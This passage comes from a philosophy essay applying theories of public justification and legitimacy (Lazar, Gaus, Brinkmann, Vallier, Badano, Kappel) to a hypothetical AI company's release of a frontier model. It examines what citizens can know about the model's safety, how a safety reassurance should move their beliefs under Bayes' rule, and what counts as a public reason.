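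Gaps in the science are different, because they affect everyone. Taylor's *Public Justification and the Reactive Attitudes* quotes an example from the philosopher Gerald Gaus: particle physics is true, but Aristotle had no reason to believe it, because he couldn't have reached it by his own reasoning. Likewise, nobody can be sure that Tarn's tests revealed everything its model can do, so Ana is no worse off on that point than Tarn's chief scientist.

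For the reader, what Lazar calls complexity is a lack of time or skill, and inscrutability is mostly a gap in the science. More reading and education help only with time and skill. Tarn also caused some of Ana's shortage of time by publishing the report together with the release, so even a quick, expert reader could not have finished it before the decision took effect.

### From an evening's reading to a degree

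The strictest standard takes people as they are, with the training and free time they already have. It cannot cover only what they currently believe or accept. Gaus considered a parallel view about justification, that one person may impose a demand on another only if the other actually agrees to it. Baccarini (2013) reports in *Having a Reason and Distributive Justice in The Order of Public Reason* that Gaus rejected this view because people can withhold agreement out of "obstinacy, selfishness, laziness, perversity, or confusion". A report that Ana has left unopened on her kitchen table is still accessible to her. But even if we include easy inquiries that people have not bothered to make, what they can find out will vary. A nurse might be able to assess a claim that her brother could not.

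Lazar avoids this by setting a single standard, under which any reasonably competent member of the political community should be able to determine whether the powerful are acting legitimately and with proper authority. He thinks that democratic citizenship requires some effort to understand things, and that it would be unfair to tailor the requirement to each person regardless of their competence or effort. The powerful need only be able to explain themselves when called on, and they can often do so by explaining how a whole system of decisions works rather than accounting for each one.

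Lazar's citizen has to judge procedure and authority, which he separates from the question of whether power serves a good purpose. This might spare Ana some of the virology but not all of it, because Lazar also wants procedures to protect people from decisions that come out right by accident. To know whether Tarn's testing would reliably catch a dangerous model, Ana would need to know something about what such a model can do.

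Gaus's standard for when a person has a sufficient reason to believe or do something comes from his book *The Order of Public Reason* (2011). As Tyndal quotes it in *Moderate Idealization and Information Acquisition Responsibilities*, the person would have to conclude, after a "respectable amount" of good reasoning, that the reason is undefeated, meaning that no other consideration overturns it. In one of Gaus's examples, a man has good reason to stay off a bridge that looks unsafe. If he is a civil engineer who has just finished a study showing that the bridge is much safer than it looks, the study defeats that reason.

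Gaus gives no number of hours and says that such judgements are "often vague and always contextual". Baccarini explains the respectable amount of reasoning as the amount a normal conscientious person would do. In *On Theorizing about Public Reason*, Gaus (2013) makes clear that the amount also depends on a person's role. An amount of thought that may have been enough for a German bus driver in 1939 would not have been enough for a minister. By the same reasoning, Tarn's directors have to think much harder about the release than Ana does.

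Tyndal objects that Gaus measures the amount of thinking, when what matters is often a particular piece of information. Someone who has spent six hours on Wikipedia may still have missed the one unplayed voicemail that mattered. Tyndal proposes that people are responsible for getting a piece of information only if they know that they face a decision that calls for it. In addition, at least one of these must hold:

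- their society or profession expects people to know it;
- they have learned from a reliable source how to get it;
- they have made a commitment that requires it;
- the stakes are exceptional and they have time for a thorough investigation.

An American who buys a house should therefore hire an inspector, but does not have to order a report on old chemical spills nearby unless, for instance, the inspector recommends one. Tyndal does not discuss AI, but the last condition might make Ana responsible for reading all forty pages, since the risk is mass harm. It would probably not require her to go to university, because Tyndal thinks it would be too much to ask someone to earn an engineering degree before deciding whether to cross a bridge.

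Relaxed feasibility would allow that. Under this standard, information is accessible to a person who could learn it with years of study, so even quantum mechanics would be accessible to Brinkmann. This is the most convenient standard for Tarn, which could say that its scores are open to anyone willing to learn enough virology.

### The standards applied to Tarn's release

None of these philosophers discusses the release of a frontier model, so the entries below extend their standards to that case. The entries show what Ana could find out if nobody disclosed anything further.

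| Question | People as they are, with an evening free | Reasonably competent citizen | Respectable amount of reasoning | Years of study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much risk is acceptable? | Her own view, but not how it compares with Tarn's, because Tarn stated no threshold | The same | The same | The same |
| What are the facts? | The published scores | How much of Tarn's case rests on evidence she cannot see | Roughly what the scores imply, with help from published expert commentary | What the scores imply, by her own judgement, but not the classified results or anything the science leaves open |
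| What procedure did Tarn follow? | Tarn's description of it | Whether the description has gaps or contradictions | Whether outside reviewers or former staff dispute it | Little more, because the logs and minutes are closed |
| Who had the right to decide? | That Tarn decided for itself | What the law and Tarn's charter allow | The main arguments about whether legal permission is enough | Those arguments in depth, though scholars still disagree about them |

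Extra study helps most with the factual question, but it cannot reveal what is in the classified file. Nor can it reveal the threshold, which Tarn could state in one sentence. The right to decide is the easiest part for an ordinary citizen to investigate, because the laws are public. The remaining dispute about that right is mostly moral, and a virologist has no special advantage in resolving it.

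### Three ways to ask for less

Brinkmann considers whether a weaker requirement, such as one that relaxes feasibility, could survive the arguments against knowable legitimacy. Brinkmann objects to relaxing feasibility because the right notion of it depends on why we want legitimacy to be knowable. If the purpose is to settle what to do or to coordinate people's moral support, knowledge that takes ten years to acquire is of little use. Baccarini quotes a similar worry about idealisation from Moon, another critic of Gaus. Anyone could get a Ph.D. in political theory and come to believe whatever a particular theorist believes. But if we attribute such beliefs to people who have not done the work, we are no longer justifying anything to them as they are.

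The best reply is that Ana does not have to do all the studying herself. Gaus points out that expert advice and the growth of social knowledge let people reach sophisticated conclusions after only an adequate amount of thinking. His example is how many reasons a person has after twenty minutes on WebMD, a medical website. If a few virologists spent years studying models like Tarn's and published their findings, Ana could learn them in an evening, provided she could tell which virologists to trust. But this reply supports the respectable-amount standard better than the relaxed one, and it doesn't work for tests that outside virologists aren't allowed to see.

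A slower standard may still suit some purposes. Lazar counts the public's ability to challenge and replace the powerful afterwards as part of legitimacy. An investigator who took three years to reconstruct what Tarn did might still help the public do that, but would be far too late to help anyone decide whether to accept the release. Brinkmann suspects that the other reasons for wanting legitimacy to be knowable also count against relaxed feasibility, but does not try to show that they do.

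Another proposal requires only that reasonable people be able to recognise legitimate power. Brinkmann objects that if "reasonable" means something like "disposed to accept the correct theory", the proposal assumes what it ought to prove, and that in its ordinary sense the word excludes very few people. The dean and tutors at Smith's college, for example, would count as reasonable, yet they could not see an injustice in front of them. Brinkmann adds that the fewer people who have to agree, the less their agreement can help to coordinate a whole society.

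A defender could avoid the dilemma by choosing the audience on a criterion that doesn't depend on what its members conclude, such as a virology degree or an elected office. Lazar similarly allows the powerful to explain themselves to the public's representatives in a secure setting where secrecy is necessary. This doesn't solve the coordination problem, though, because Ana isn't in the room and has to take the representatives' word. It also matters who chooses the representatives, because if Tarn does, it decides who is in a position to find it at fault.

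The third proposal is to maximise knowability, so that as many people as possible can recognise legitimacy in as many cases as possible. Brinkmann objects that its supporters could no longer reject a theory simply because it sometimes leaves people unable to recognise legitimacy, which is Peter's reason for rejecting fact-based accounts. They would also have replaced a prohibition with a target, and that change needs its own argument, as a move from "don't kill" to "kill as few as necessary" would. And the target would favour crude theories over better ones, since crude theories are easier to apply. For example, anyone could apply a rule that companies may release any model below a certain size, but the rule might permit a small, dangerous model.

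Brinkmann mentions in a note that "as many people" and "as many cases" can conflict. Tarn would face this conflict if it had to choose between a technical appendix that would let a few hundred specialists check dozens of claims and a plain summary that would let everyone check three.

A defender's best option is to drop the idea of maximising. Lazar holds that legitimacy comes in degrees, so a release that people can partly assess might be more legitimate, other things being equal, than one they cannot assess at all. Brinkmann treats legitimacy as all-or-nothing in this paper, but accepts that knowability may be worth having when weighed against other concerns. On this view, Ana has a real complaint about the classified test, and Tarn or the agency can answer it by showing that publishing would do more harm. This seems the most defensible of the weaker requirements, although it gives up the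 idea that power is legitimate only if people can know that it is.

### When the secret-keeper can lower the bar

Anyone who sets a feasibility standard has to decide whether to treat existing secrets as fixed. The test of Tarn's model is secret because someone decided to classify it, whereas no one kept quantum mechanics from Brinkmann.

Ana cannot read the file, so nobody can fairly blame her for not knowing what is in it. But if Tarn judges its own conduct by what she can find out, it could improve its public justification by concealing evidence against it. On Gaus's definition, a person's reason is sufficient if a respectable amount of reasoning would turn up nothing to defeat it. Suppose the classified test found a leak in the filters, and Tarn's one sentence about the test leaves this out. The better Tarn and the agency hide the leak, the less likely a conscientious reader is to discover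 it, and the stronger Ana's reasons for accepting the release become.

Taylor discusses a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams that has the same structure. Alice orders a gin and tonic, and the bartender hands her a glass of petrol. As Taylor reads Gaus, whether Alice has a reason to take a sip depends on what she justifiably believes, and she has every reason to believe the glass holds gin. That may be a fair description of Alice, but if the bartender knew about the petrol, he could hardly defend himself by saying that her belief was justified.

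Requiring a company to make its release as knowable as possible has the same weakness. If secrets are treated as fixed, a company that has locked everything away already meets this requirement. A strict requirement that the release be knowable works better, because a release fails it when the company locks things away. Lazar takes this view when he writes that if the community cannot determine whether power is legitimate, "you already have your answer".

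A fairer standard would be what Ana could find out if everyone who held evidence disclosed whatever they had no good reason to withhold. Hiding its threshold or an embarrassing training record would then not help Tarn meet the standard, but test questions that might help an attacker could stay private. Gaus's remark about ministers also supports this standard. People with more power have to take more care, so Tarn cannot excuse its own ignorance or silence by how little a bus driver could be expected to know.

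Somebody still has to decide which reasons for secrecy are good, and Tarn and the agency both have an interest in the answer. Good reasons may excuse the agency for keeping the file closed, but Ana still knows no more about the filters than she would if the agency were hiding a scandal.

### A reassurance that would come either way

The public must be able to find out when a model is unsafe as well as when it is safe. If Tarn would have made nearly the same announcement about an unsafe model, Ana learns very little from it.

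Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how little the public can be expected to find out. The rule is simplest when probabilities are written as odds, so that 90% becomes 9 to 1.

posterior odds = prior odds × P(statement if safe) ÷ P(statement if unsafe)

The prior odds are Ana's odds that the model is safe before she hears the statement, and the posterior odds are her odds afterwards. Suppose she starts out 90% confident, which is prior odds of 9 to 1. Suppose a company like Tarn would issue its reassurance 95% of the time if the model were safe, and 80% of the time if it were unsafe, because its tests miss things and it is eager to launch. (These numbers are invented.) Multiplying her prior odds by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, gives posterior odds of about 10.7 to 1, a probability of about 91.4%.

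The same result is easier to see with a thousand such releases. On Ana's assumptions, 900 of the models are safe, and 855 of those come with a reassurance. The other 100 are unsafe, and 80 of those come with one too. So 855 of the 935 reassurances are true, which is again 91.4%. Ana was already 90% confident before Tarn said anything, so the reassurance raised her confidence by only about 1.4 percentage points.

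She also fails the two-way test. If the model is unsafe, she will still hear the reassurance four times out of five, and when she does, she will be as confident as if the model were safe. Studying the statement longer does not change this. To pass, she would have to find something in the report that would probably have looked different if the model were dangerous.

She would have learned more if Tarn had issued no statement. Of the thousand companies, 65 issue none, and 45 of those have safe models, so her confidence should then have dropped to about 69%.

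A weak reassurance is even less useful when people disagree, which is when public justification is meant to help. Suppose Ana's neighbour Ben thinks there is only a 50% chance that the model is safe. The same statement should raise his estimate to about 54%, leaving the two of them almost as far apart as before. Now suppose Tarn would issue the statement only 10% of the time if the model were unsafe. Ana's estimate would then be about 98.8% and Ben's about 90.5%. They could still disagree about how much risk is acceptable, but their estimates of whether the model is safe would be much closer.

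Lazar similarly argues that people who do not know how the powerful reach their decisions must assign "some substantial probability" to the process being unreliable. So Ana should not put the chance of a false reassurance near zero just because Tarn sounds careful. Tarn's sincerity would not be enough either. Anthropic did not know about the contractor gap when it published its February 2026 risk report, and it would presumably have published the same words if the filters had been on, so the report gave readers no evidence about whether they were.

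For its reassurance to be better evidence of safety, Tarn has to become less likely to give it when the model is unsafe. Tarn could announce before testing which score would stop the release, so that it could not quietly change the threshold afterwards. This would help only if a dangerous model would get such a score and Tarn had to publish the result whatever it was.

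## Which reasons count as public reasons

Even if Tarn committed itself in advance to a score that would stop the release, it would still have to tell the public why the remaining risk is worth taking. It might mention diseases that the model could help to cure, or its founder's belief that God wants people to build such machines. A public reason is one suitable for justifying the use of power to citizens who disagree about religion, morals and the good life. The potential cures could provide a public reason, but the founder's belief presumably could not. Theorists disagree about which reasons qualify, and about whether factual claims must meet the same standard.

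Most accounts of public reason start from Rawls. He thought free people will always disagree about religion and morals, however intelligent and well-meaning they are, because evidence is complex, concepts are vague and people's experiences differ. He called these causes the burdens of judgement. Under his liberal principle of legitimacy, political power is proper only when its holders act under a constitution whose essentials they can reasonably expect all citizens to endorse. He therefore thought people deciding fundamental political questions should argue from values that citizens can hold whatever their religion, such as freedom, equality and fair cooperation. They will often still balance those values differently, in which case they vote.

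Citizens need facts as well as values to judge what a model can do. Rawls let them rely on common sense and on "the methods and conclusions of science when these are not controversial". This does not help Tarn much. It allows appeals to the undisputed fact that some pathogens spread before symptoms appear, but the three chemists who rated Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 could not agree on the extent of its knowledge.

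Rawls also limited who has to reason in this way. Badano (2025) explains in *Public Reason, Values in Science, and the Shifting Boundaries of the Political Forum* that the duty falls on judges, legislators, chief executives, candidates for office and citizens when they vote. Rawls wrote in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* that the duty does not apply to the "background culture" of civil society, which seems to include companies. He might therefore have let Tarn give any reason it liked, while holding the officials who license the model to a stricter standard. Applying that standard to Tarn's own announcement goes beyond Rawls and depends on treating the release as an exercise of power.

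### Shareable, accessible and intelligible reasons

Kevin Vallier distinguishes three accounts of what makes a reason public. They differ over evaluative standards, meaning the values and rules of evidence that people use to judge whether someone is justified in holding a reason. Applied to Tarn, they come out like this:

| Account | A reason that Tarn gives is public if and only if |
|---|---|
| Shareability | by standards that everyone shares, it is a justified reason for every citizen |
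| Accessibility | by standards that everyone shares, Tarn is justified in holding it |
| Intelligibility | by Tarn's own standards, Tarn is justified in holding it |

In each case the other citizens, usually idealised to some degree, have to be able to see that the condition holds.

Vallier uses "justified" to mean only that the person makes no gross error. Badano and Bonotti (2019), in *Rescuing Public Reason Liberalism's Accessibility Requirement*, suggest examples such as overlooking a counterexample or giving almost no weight to an important value. Tarn would make the second kind of error if it added up the benefits to its customers and left out bystanders. Because this standard is low, an accessible reason is quite different from accessible knowledge. Tarn's reason can be accessible to Ana and still rest on a mistake that she could not discover.

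Shareability excludes nearly every reason, because real citizens never all accept both a law and the reason for it. Badano and Bonotti agree with Vallier that better-informed citizens would not either, because of the burdens of judgement. Vallier also argued against accessibility, which looks like a sensible compromise, in *Against Public Reason Liberalism's Accessibility Requirement* (2011). His main argument relies on natural theology, which argues for God's existence from reason alone. Reasonable people cannot dismiss such arguments out of hand, so he counts them as accessible. If some of them also support the reliability of the Bible or the Pope, then religious testimony becomes accessible too, which supporters of the requirement wanted to prevent. Vallier would rather admit every intelligible reason. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Liberal Politics and Public Faith Beyond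 Separation*, he is deeply concerned that the usual theories favour secular citizens over religious ones.

Badano and Bonotti reply that sharing a standard includes agreeing about where it applies. Kant often analysed concepts but denied that doing so could establish anything about God. Kierkegaard, a devout believer, thought human reason could not know God. So people do not share the standard that natural theology needs, whereas nearly everyone, including most religious people, accepts that scientific methods apply to the natural world. Badano and Bonotti also object to Vallier's alternative. If Ana can see only that the founder's belief makes sense by the founder's own standards, she has confirmed that the reason is private.

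This seems a good answer about God, but it leaves open how general a shared standard may be. Badano and Bonotti use five criteria for science from the historian Thomas Kuhn: a theory should be accurate, consistent, broad in scope, simple and fruitful. Ward and Creel (2024), in *To Hedge or Not to Hedge*, think these are too general to show whether a particular claim has enough support. They look to more specific rules, such as the requirement that conclusions about a population come from a random sample. Everybody wants Tarn's tests to be accurate, but virologists could reasonably disagree about whether a written exam predicts what an attacker would achieve in a laboratory. Tarn's claim therefore has a good chance of being accessible if the shared standards are Kuhn's criteria, but it may not be accessible if they include a rule about written exams. The rules cannot be too specific, however,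 because people who agreed on every detail of how to weigh the evidence would also agree on the conclusion, and accessibility would no longer differ from shareability.

Most citizens could not apply either sort of standard to a virology test. Badano and Bonotti therefore ask only for accessibility "in principle". A history teacher could have studied climate science instead, at least well enough to follow the experts' reasoning, and that makes their reasons accessible to her. Bellolio (2019), in *Quine, Science, and Political Liberalism*, draws a related argument from the philosopher W.V.O. Quine, that scientific reasoning is an improved form of everyday reasoning and not a different kind of thing. But Badano and Bonotti agree with Vallier that we cannot credit people with reasons based on information they "cannot possibly collect". Even if the history teacher had learned virology, she could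 not have obtained the results of Tarn's classified test.

One version of accessibility does not require shared standards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "convergence" theorists think a policy can be publicly justified when different points of view each provide good grounds for it. Kugelberg (2021), in *Civic equality as a democratic basis for public reason*, adapts this idea to single reasons. On this version, a reason is accessible to a citizen if it is justified by standards that the citizen holds, whether or not anyone else holds them, and it is public if it is accessible to every moderately idealised citizen.

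In Kugelberg's example, a liberal egalitarian and a Christian both think the law should care for the vulnerable, one because of her politics and the other because of the Bible. They draw opposite conclusions about assisted dying, yet each can engage with the other's argument. But someone who doesn't believe in the Christian's God can only reject the reason "God commands that we should care for the vulnerable", without engaging with it. Kugelberg thinks that a state fails to treat people as equals when it justifies laws to them in terms they cannot engage with. In practice, he expects his version and the ordinary one to admit mostly the same reasons. Some common ground may be unavoidable when a reason concerns facts. In *Public Reason, Non-Public Reasons, and the Accessibility Requirement*, Tyndal (2019) argues that even convergence theorists should accept shared standards of inference and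 evidence.

### Whether facts need public justification too

Ana and Ben, whose estimates of the model's safety started at 90% and 50%, might agree completely about how much risk is acceptable. Kappel (2017), in *Fact-dependent policy disagreements and political legitimacy*, describes a society divided in the same way. The Affirmers believe some factual claim and the Deniers reject it. They would all support the same policy if they agreed on the fact, but neither side has changed its mind after long debate. Kappel assumes that both sides could be rational, since they may have different background beliefs and trust different authorities.

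For Kappel, legitimacy is supposed to help when people cannot agree on the right policy. They should still be able to recognise and respect a legitimate one, so legitimacy has to be easier to identify than rightness. Kappel considers the familiar accounts of what could make a policy legitimate and concludes that none meets all the requirements when the dispute is about facts.

In *Science as Public Reason and the Controversiality Objection*, Kappel (2021) defends a more definite answer, that a factual claim that matters to policy is part of public reason if and only if experts in the relevant, well-functioning scientific institutions have reached a consensus on it. The controversiality objection is that sincere, rational and well-informed citizens sometimes reject the consensus, as some do on climate change or vaccines. Kappel's reply, which he calls dogmatism, is to keep the principle because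 there are good philosophical grounds for it, while conceding that not every minimally rational and well-informed person will accept it. This is a serious problem for a theory of public justification, because it seems to give up the commitment that Brinkmann calls reflexivity, that the principle should itself be justifiable to everyone.

Ward and Creel do not think consensus is the right test. Early in the Covid pandemic, scientists disagreed about masks and school closures, and governments still had to act. Tobacco companies paid researchers to obscure the evidence on lung cancer, which delayed a consensus that policymakers should not have had to wait for. Companies can also manufacture consensus, for instance by funding research that leads scientists to agree too early on the merits of a lucrative drug. The Covid example is harder for Kappel to answer than the examples about companies,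 which he can answer, as Ward and Creel admit in a note, because institutions that industry has corrupted are arguably not functioning well.

Tarn's claim fails Kappel's test in any case. Outside experts cannot reach a consensus about a safety test they have not seen, and a panel that Tarn picked and did not name hardly counts as a scientific institution.

This failure matters only if facts need public justification. Bellolio (2025), in *The Liberal Duty of Factual Justification*, examines two arguments that they do not. One is that facts are not important enough to people. The philosopher Harry Brighouse, for example, argues that changing our moral beliefs can change who we are, while changing our empirical beliefs does not. The other is that factual disputes are easy to resolve, because we can ask the experts. Bellolio points out that if facts were exempt, a president could refuse to act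 on climate change by claiming it is a hoax, and the theory would provide no basis for objecting.

Bellolio gives three arguments for a duty to justify facts. The inseparability argument is that people's factual beliefs are tied to their values and identities, as belief in the resurrection is to Christianity, or beliefs about climate change are to party loyalty in the United States. The equivalence argument is that a coercive policy usually needs both a value and a fact to support it, so there is no good reason to demand justification for the value but not the fact. The argument from epistemic pluralism is that citizens disagree about what counts as reliable knowledge, and that many who reject an expert consensus are sincere, reason as well as anyone, and have only been "epistemically unlucky" in whom they trusted.

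The equivalence argument is the strongest of these in Tarn's case, because Tarn's decision depends on the leak rate at least as much as on any value. "We respect human life" justifies nothing unless the filters work. Hardly anyone's identity depends on how often a filter leaks, although attitudes to AI in general could become part of people's identity. The argument from pluralism supports a duty to justify policy but doesn't settle how much evidence that takes. Bellolio says that people with fringe beliefs are owed a justification but that policy need not accommodate them, and leaves open what would satisfy that duty. A developer could therefore accept the duty and still dispute how much evidence it has to publish.

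### Where values enter a safety claim

Bellolio's equivalence argument treats facts and values as separate, but in a safety claim, values also affect what counts as a fact. Tarn's phrase "no serious help" contains a judgement about tolerable risk. Two further judgements are harder to see because they concern how much evidence is enough.

When tests are inconclusive, what a company says about them depends on the burden of proof. Anthropic was unsure whether Mythos 5.1 would help amateurs, so it assumed the model would. Another company with the same results could have written that it found no clear evidence of serious help. Both statements would be accurate, but they would give readers opposite impressions.

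The other judgement is about how bad each kind of mistake would be. Philosophers of science call the chance of a mistaken conclusion inductive risk, and argue that scientists have to weigh the harm of a false positive against that of a false negative when they decide how much evidence to require. If a false reassurance about Tarn's model would be *F* times as bad as needlessly holding back a safe one, releasing the model does less expected harm only if the odds that it is safe are better than *F* to 1. After reading Tarn's statement, Ana put those odds at about 10.7 to 1. On that evidence, she should support the release if she thinks a false reassurance would be five times as bad as a needless delay, and oppose it if she thinks it would be a hundred times as bad.

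Such choices can be hidden in the statistics. Badano discusses a study of university science departments that had kept 41% of their women and 47.2% of their men. Researchers usually call a difference significant if its p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance, is below 0.05. Two suitable standard tests gave 0.047 and 0.05, so only the first result was significant. The choice between them depends partly on whether it is worse to miss real discrimination or to spend public money on a problem that does not exist.

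Badano concludes that scientists who advise governments are bound by public reason, even though Rawls left scientists outside the political forum. If advisers could use any values they liked, a government that followed their advice would be acting on those values without knowing it. Badano therefore requires advisers' value judgements to be independent of any religion or complete philosophy of life, to treat citizens as free and equal, and to give basic rights and opportunities special priority over the general good. An adviser on genetically modified crops should ignore the idea that such crops pervert the natural order, but may consider the risk that a few multinationals will control agricultural research. Likewise, an adviser on Tarn's model should disregard any belief that thinking machines are blasphemous.

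Badano says that advisers who weigh public health against costs to industry should give some priority to health. That favours a demanding standard of evidence for Tarn, since the risk is mass harm and the cost of delay is partly lost revenue. It does not settle the matter, because a delay could also lead to deaths if the model speeds up medical research.

On Badano's view, researchers have more freedom and may work from other values if they share their data and say what judgements they made. Advisers can then "backtrack", which means finding the value judgements in a study and working out what conclusions would have followed from acceptable ones. The agency that tested Tarn's model was in effect an adviser. To backtrack through Tarn's own tests, it would have needed the raw results and the grading rules as well as the scores. The public has a similar difficulty with the agency, which "raised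 no objection" without saying how strong the evidence would have to be for it to object.

Many philosophers think scientists should use the public's values instead of their own. Badano objects that the public seldom agrees, and that its views can be biased or cruel. Supporters usually respond by filtering out the worst views, but then the choice of filter largely determines which values scientists use. Smith (2024), in *Science Policy Advising and Political Legitimacy*, accepts the related complaint that existing accounts of this kind do not deal adequately with marginalised groups. Tarn could still learn something useful from a survey about how much risk people will tolerate, but could not use it to show that the minority who tolerate less are being unreasonable.

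### Hedged claims

A scientist can avoid some of these judgements by claiming less. Ward and Creel imagine researchers who test a drug on rodents with a version of Parkinson's disease. The researchers cannot agree that it "slows the progression of Parkinson's disease", because some distrust animal models and others want to know how the drug works first. But they might all accept that it slows the disease in these rodents by four to six weeks. They might also accept that if human patients respond as rats do, the drug slows Parkinson's. Ward and Creel argue that hedges like these make an inaccessible claim accessible, because its justification no longer depends on a standard that some people reject.

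Tarn could hedge in the same way by replacing "no serious help" with: "Forty untrained volunteers did no better on our planning tasks with the model than with a search engine. If those tasks resemble what an attacker would have to do, the model gives untrained people little help." (The numbers are invented.) Readers could then see which part is a result and which is an assumption, and a virologist could dispute the assumption without accusing anyone of lying.

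The philosopher Gregor Betz hoped that scientists could hedge their claims until they were virtually certain and contained no value judgements. Ward and Creel reply that such claims would often be useless, like a forecast that the average temperature will change by between −5°C and 15°C over a century. They want only enough hedging to bring a claim within shared standards, and they admit that even this much can make the claim too complicated for the public to follow.

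They also consider the objection that hedging only hands the decision to someone else, who still has to decide what to do. They answer that elected officials have proper ways to decide, such as voting or postponement, that a laboratory lacks. This is a fair answer for a scientist who advises a government, but not for Tarn, which both makes the claim and decides on the release. If Tarn hedges the claim carefully and then launches, it has still made the disputed assumption, so even a well-hedged claim needs a further reason to connect it to the decision.

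### Three reasons for releasing the model

Suppose Tarn considers three such reasons: "the benefits outweigh a stated risk", "our tests show it is safe but we cannot show them", and "a rival would release it anyway". The philosophers do not discuss these cases, so the verdicts below extend their accounts.

| Account | Benefits outweigh a stated risk | Tests that nobody can see | A rival would do it anyway |
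|---|---|---|---|
| Shareability | Fails, because people weigh benefits and risks differently | Fails | Fails |
| Accessibility | Passes, if Tarn shows where its figures come from and counts everyone at risk | Fails | Passes, if Tarn has evidence about the rival |
| Convergence accessibility | Passes on the same conditions | Fails | Probably passes on the same condition |
| Intelligibility | Passes | Doubtful | Passes |
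| Expert consensus | Covers only the risk figure, and only if experts agree on it | Fails, unless independent experts have seen the tests and agree | Fails, because experts have no consensus about one company's plans |

Suppose Tarn argues that its model's benefits outweigh the risk. It predicts that the model will save 10,000 lives a year by speeding up drug research. It puts the yearly chance that someone uses the model to kill a million people at one in 100,000, which averages ten deaths a year. Ben can dispute the one in 100,000. Ana can object that the model may endanger different people from those it saves, and that nobody asked the people it endangers. Both can see what Tarn's argument is and where they disagree with it, so the reason can be public even though they reject it.

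The reason that relies on hidden tests has a different weakness, which is that outsiders cannot see whether Tarn tested without gross error. The standard itself is shared, since nearly everyone agrees that testing is a good way to find out whether something is safe. Accessibility in principle does not help, because it lets us imagine that Ana has more training but not that she has read a closed file. Even intelligibility is doubtful, because without knowing what the tests found, she cannot tell whether Tarn's belief is justified by Tarn's own standards. If the tests would teach attackers what to try, that is a public reason for keeping them secret, but it does not support releasing the AI.

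"A rival would release it anyway" is easy to understand but hard to establish, because it depends on the rival's model being as capable, coming out about as soon, and having no better filters. It also depends on the claim that a second dangerous model adds little to the risk from the first, which is false if the two models' filters miss different things. People who think that one is responsible for one's own acts, whatever others do, will give the reason little weight, but they can still assess it. The reason is also somewhat circular. If Tarn and its rival each release because the other would, both may be right about the other, but only because they reason in the same way. An official could take this as an argument for restraining both.

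A reason can pass all of these tests except shareability and still rest on a false premise. Bellolio retells an example from the historian Yuval Noah Harari. For centuries the Catholic Church based its claim to political rule in Europe on the Donation of Constantine, a decree in which the Roman emperor supposedly gave the popes control of the Western Empire. The argument combined a value, that people ought to respect ancient decrees, with a factual claim, that Constantine had issued this one. A medieval reader could follow the argument and accept it without gross error. But the decree was an eighth-century forgery, and the argument failed once scholars showed this, although nobody had refuted the value.

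Tarn's figures could be false too. If the filters leak and the real chance of an attack is one in fifty a year, the average is 20,000 deaths a year, and the benefits no longer outweigh the risk. Tarn's reason would still be of an acceptable kind. A theorist could require the premises of a public reason to be true, in which case the release was never justified. But Ana could not have discovered this by examining the argument, and medieval readers could not have learned much by examining theirs. The papal court both produced the forged decree and relied on it, just as Tarn supplies and relies on the figure of one in 100,000.

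## Why giving reasons is not the same as explaining a decision

Suppose Tarn's figures are right and its model will save far more people than it endangers. That would be a good reason to release it, but Ana would still not know how Tarn reached its decision. Tarn could publish the same argument whether its directors weighed the benefits for months before agreeing to launch, or fixed the launch date first and asked someone to write up the benefits afterwards.

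Lazar would call this argument a mere justification, because it shows only why an act is permissible (*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, 2023 revision). An explanation shows how and why the act came about. From a mere justification, people can learn whether power served a good purpose, but not whether its holders used it in the right way or had the right to use it. Bad decisions have no sound justification, but they can still be explained, and Lazar thinks they may be the decisions people most need explained.

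One of Lazar's examples is Robodebt, an automated Australian system that sent thousands of debt notices to benefit recipients it classed as overpaid. The government could have justified the scheme by saying that people should repay money they were never owed, and few would have disagreed. But a class action revealed that the system relied on "income averaging", a rule that he says it should not have applied. Considering whether people should repay their debts could not have revealed that rule.

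### The publicity requirement

Lazar's argument covers high-stakes power that people use to govern, that is, to set, apply and enforce an institution's norms. He says this power needs both democratic authorisation and procedural legitimacy, which means that its holders keep within limits, apply known rules consistently and answer to challenges. He argues that neither is possible unless the people who authorise the power can find out whether its holders meet these standards, which he calls the publicity requirement. The powerful must therefore be able to explain themselves, because nobody can judge how a decision was made, or by whom, without information about both.

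Procedural legitimacy needs publicity partly because people cannot hold an official to a rule if they cannot tell whether the official broke it. Rules are also supposed to restore some equality between the powerful and everyone else, and Lazar thinks that exercising power secretly undermines this. He even says that if you cannot tell whether you are being treated as an equal, you are not. That seems too strong, because an official who handles every file scrupulously in a locked room may still be treating people as equals. The claim is more plausible when applied to relationships, which depend partly on how the people in them understand them.

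On authority, Lazar compares authorisation to consent. Consent means little if people do not know what they are consenting to, and they can withdraw it only if they can tell that it is still in force. Other people may need to know about it too. If you lend someone your car while you are abroad, a neighbour who sees them driving off has reason to intervene, unless the driver can show your keys or you have told the neighbour about the loan.

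Lazar's main example is a town that appoints 100 special litter constables. A computer picks them at random and notifies them directly, and nobody keeps a record. One of them orders you to pick up some litter that you did not drop. A genuine constable's order would give you some reason to obey, but you cannot tell this person from an ordinary busybody. Lazar concludes that the town failed to give the constables authority, because their authority consists partly in other people's knowledge, or reasonable belief, that they have it.

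Brinkmann, who thinks people can be under an authority they cannot recognise, could say instead that the constable has authority and you have a good excuse for ignoring it. The example does not show which description is right, but either way the constable should not blame you for walking on.

The town could also fix the problem easily with badges and a public register, which would show who the constables are without revealing how the computer picked them. Tarn could likewise publish who approved the release, under what law, and who had the power to stop it, and none of this would help an attacker. Protecting a classified test is a reason to withhold its results, but not to hide who made the decision.

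Lazar wants to know which rules the decision-makers applied, what evidence they used, whether a small change in the data would have reversed the result, and who was responsible. He also wants an audit trail leading back to the public's authorisation, but he does not ask for an account of a neural network's inner workings. To meet these demands, Tarn would have to describe its testing and any internal objections.

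Most of this is easier for Ana to follow than virology, but she would still have to take Tarn's word for it. A company that can invent a justification can also invent the minutes of a meeting. Lazar requires that people be able to determine whether power is legitimate, so a false explanation would not be enough, however clear it was. Somebody therefore still has to check when a company explains its decision, but they have to check the company's records instead of the biology.

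### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Many people think accuracy matters more than explanation when the stakes are high. Most patients would choose a treatment that doctors can't explain over one they can, if it worked better. By the same reasoning, if Tarn's safety process reliably gets the right answer, Ana should not care much how.

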